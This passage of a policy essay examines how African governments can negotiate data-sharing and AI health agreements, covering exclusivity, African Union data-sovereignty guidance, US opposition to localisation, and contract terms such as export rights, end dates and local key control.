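A country may have to choose between a high price and many partners. Suppose one company would pay $5 million for exclusive access, while others would pay $1 million each for shared access. Sharing would bring in more money only with more than five buyers, and a small country may not find that many. Sharing can still be the better choice if the country wants good tools at low prices, since suppliers have to bid against each other.

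Patients may be less keen than an economist on supplying the same data to several partners, because each partner with individual-level data holds another copy that hackers can steal. Repeated supply is therefore more attractive for speech that people have agreed to publish than for hospital files. As a partial remedy for exclusivity, the African Union suggests making platforms and cloud companies license essential data to competitors on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A small country acting alone would find such a rule hard to enforce against a foreign company.

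### Who decides where data goes

The African Union treats data sovereignty as African countries' capacity to manage their own data and benefit from its movement. It distinguishes this from data localisation, which requires companies to store data inside the country. Its Data Policy Framework advises against strict localisation, according to a 2023 summary by the privacy association IAPP, *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization*.

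The African Union has practical reasons for this advice. Keeping the only copy of a country's data at home may make the data more vulnerable to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance, some countries lack enough data centres, and requiring duplicate copies is expensive for local firms. The African Union wants governments to weigh costs and benefits for particular kinds of data and to check for harm to human rights. It also recommends "politically neutral partnerships", which are hard to find because most of the large suppliers are American or Chinese.

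Members have been slow to act on such guidance. At least 44 African countries have data protection laws, but CIPESA's *Towards Regulation of App Based Health Data in Africa* reports that few have turned the continental frameworks into enforceable rules. More than three years after the African Union published its framework, experts at a December workshop in Addis Ababa were still reviewing draft rules on cross-border data flows, according to Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*.

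National data protection laws may matter more in the meantime. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor to* (2026) reports that many governments now regulate AI through them instead of waiting for separate AI laws. Munga's *Locked In* (2026) argues that governments should use them to bargain as well as to refuse. Zimbabwe's act, for example, lets the regulator set conditions for further use of genetic, biometric and health data. In Ghana and Kenya, anyone who wants to use data for a purpose incompatible with the original one needs separate authorisation. A ministry could grant that authorisation in return for money, tools or a share in products.

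A law helps in a negotiation because officials can say that it forbids a clause. Ghana seems to have done roughly this. Development Diaries' *Who Owns Africa’s Health Data?* reports that Ghana let a US deadline of 24 April 2026 pass after comparing the terms with its legal requirements. The proposal would have suspended protections in Ghana's data and public health laws.

Munga's other examples are less clear. She wrote in June 2026 that Kenya's High Court had suspended the health agreement in December 2025 based on the country's data protection and digital health laws. But when the court struck the agreement down in December 2026, it did so because of a lack of public participation. Zimbabwe mainly complained that it had no guarantee of benefiting from any discoveries, and Zambia had copper to bargain with. Governments that needed money quickly mostly did not use the laws they had. Munga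 herself points out that more than 20 African countries signed, many with relevant data laws in force, and that Kenya's case was exceptional in reaching the courts. Munga and Mosero count 22 signatures within three months.

The United States has campaigned against data sovereignty rules. In a cable dated 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose "unnecessarily burdensome" regulations, including data localisation requirements (*U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*, Reuters, carried by CP24, 2026). He argued that such regulations raise costs and security risks, limit AI and cloud services, and give governments power they can use for censorship. His main example was European privacy law. He also accused China of combining attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that give it access to other countries' data.

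Parts of this argument are sound. The African Union shares some of the worries about cost and security, and local storage would not protect a Zimbabwean activist from the Zimbabwean state. But China is accused of combining infrastructure with data access, and the American health agreements do the same by paying for record systems and giving US officials access to data in them.

The US also restricts foreign access to its own citizens' data. *The US AI health data collision* (Sherman, 2026) describes a Justice Department programme, in full effect since April 2025, that limits sales of large amounts of sensitive data on Americans to six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. The eight senators who questioned Rubio in August contrasted such protections with US health data agreements in Africa. Their *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries*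 (Senator Warnock's office, 2026) cites the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned companies not to weaken the security of Americans' data at the behest of foreign powers.

The two American positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the US restricts transfers to six governments it regards as hostile, whereas a localisation law can apply to every foreign company. But by restricting those transfers, the US accepts that bulk health data can be a security matter, and it is hard to see why this would be true only of Americans' data.

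Sovereignty in this sense belongs to governments, and patients may want something else. Speaking to African Business, Akhil Bhardwaj, a lecturer at the University of Bath, asked whether a government has the right to give away data that its citizens created. He knew of no legal framework that settles who owns such data. A government could get the terms it wants from the United States and still ignore its patients.

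### Contract terms that would reduce dependence

There is little evidence that any contract term prevents dependence, partly because most of these agreements are new. But the case for some terms is much stronger than for others.

The best protection against lock-in is a right to export complete records in a documented format that another supplier can read. The African Union recommends portability rights and standard contract terms that let public bodies retrieve and delete data held by cloud companies. A ministry should also practise the export every year, because it can't rely on an untested right if the company goes bankrupt. Babyl's closure shows the risk, since Rwandan clinics had never been able to see its consultation records. There is no comparable case yet of an export right saving a service.

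A ban on exclusivity has the best direct evidence. The African recordings in WAXAL reduced the error rates of speech models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, so the same data can improve competing products. This isn't evidence that sharing the data got better prices for the communities who recorded it.

End dates are easy to write into a contract and easy to check. Access to data should end when the funding does, but Uganda's agreement gives the US two more years. Kenya's term is seven years, while the American template allows up to 25, which suggests that suppliers and donors will accept shorter terms. The contract should also say whether, when access ends, the supplier must delete any model trained on the data or give the ministry a copy that it can run itself.

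Hosting data locally does not fully protect it from foreign access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad, so a data centre in Nairobi run by an American company is still partly within reach of US law. Local hosting gives more protection when a local organisation runs the servers, keeps the only encryption keys and lets foreign partners run approved queries that return totals.

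A share in resulting products is the most attractive term and the hardest to enforce, because one country's records may be a small part of a model's training data. None of the African deals has yet produced a documented royalty. Free or low-cost use of the finished tool for a fixed number of years would be easier to check than a percentage of profits and would help patients sooner.

Experience with tied aid suggests that written terms are not enough on their own. By 2020, donors had formally untied 91.5% of the aid covered by the OECD recommendation, yet about half of contract value in 2019 and 2020 still went to suppliers from the donor's own country. According to Devex's *OECD pushes fix on untied aid, Japan pushes back*, Australia and the United Kingdom reported all their 2016 aid as untied, but 93% and 90% of their contract value went to their own firms. Those firms may sometimes have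 made the best offer, but they are unlikely to have done so nearly every time.

The OECD asks donors to publish the contracts they offer and who wins them, so that outsiders can compare the rules with the results. Ministries could likewise publish each AI agreement, the price after the credits end, and the result of the latest export test.
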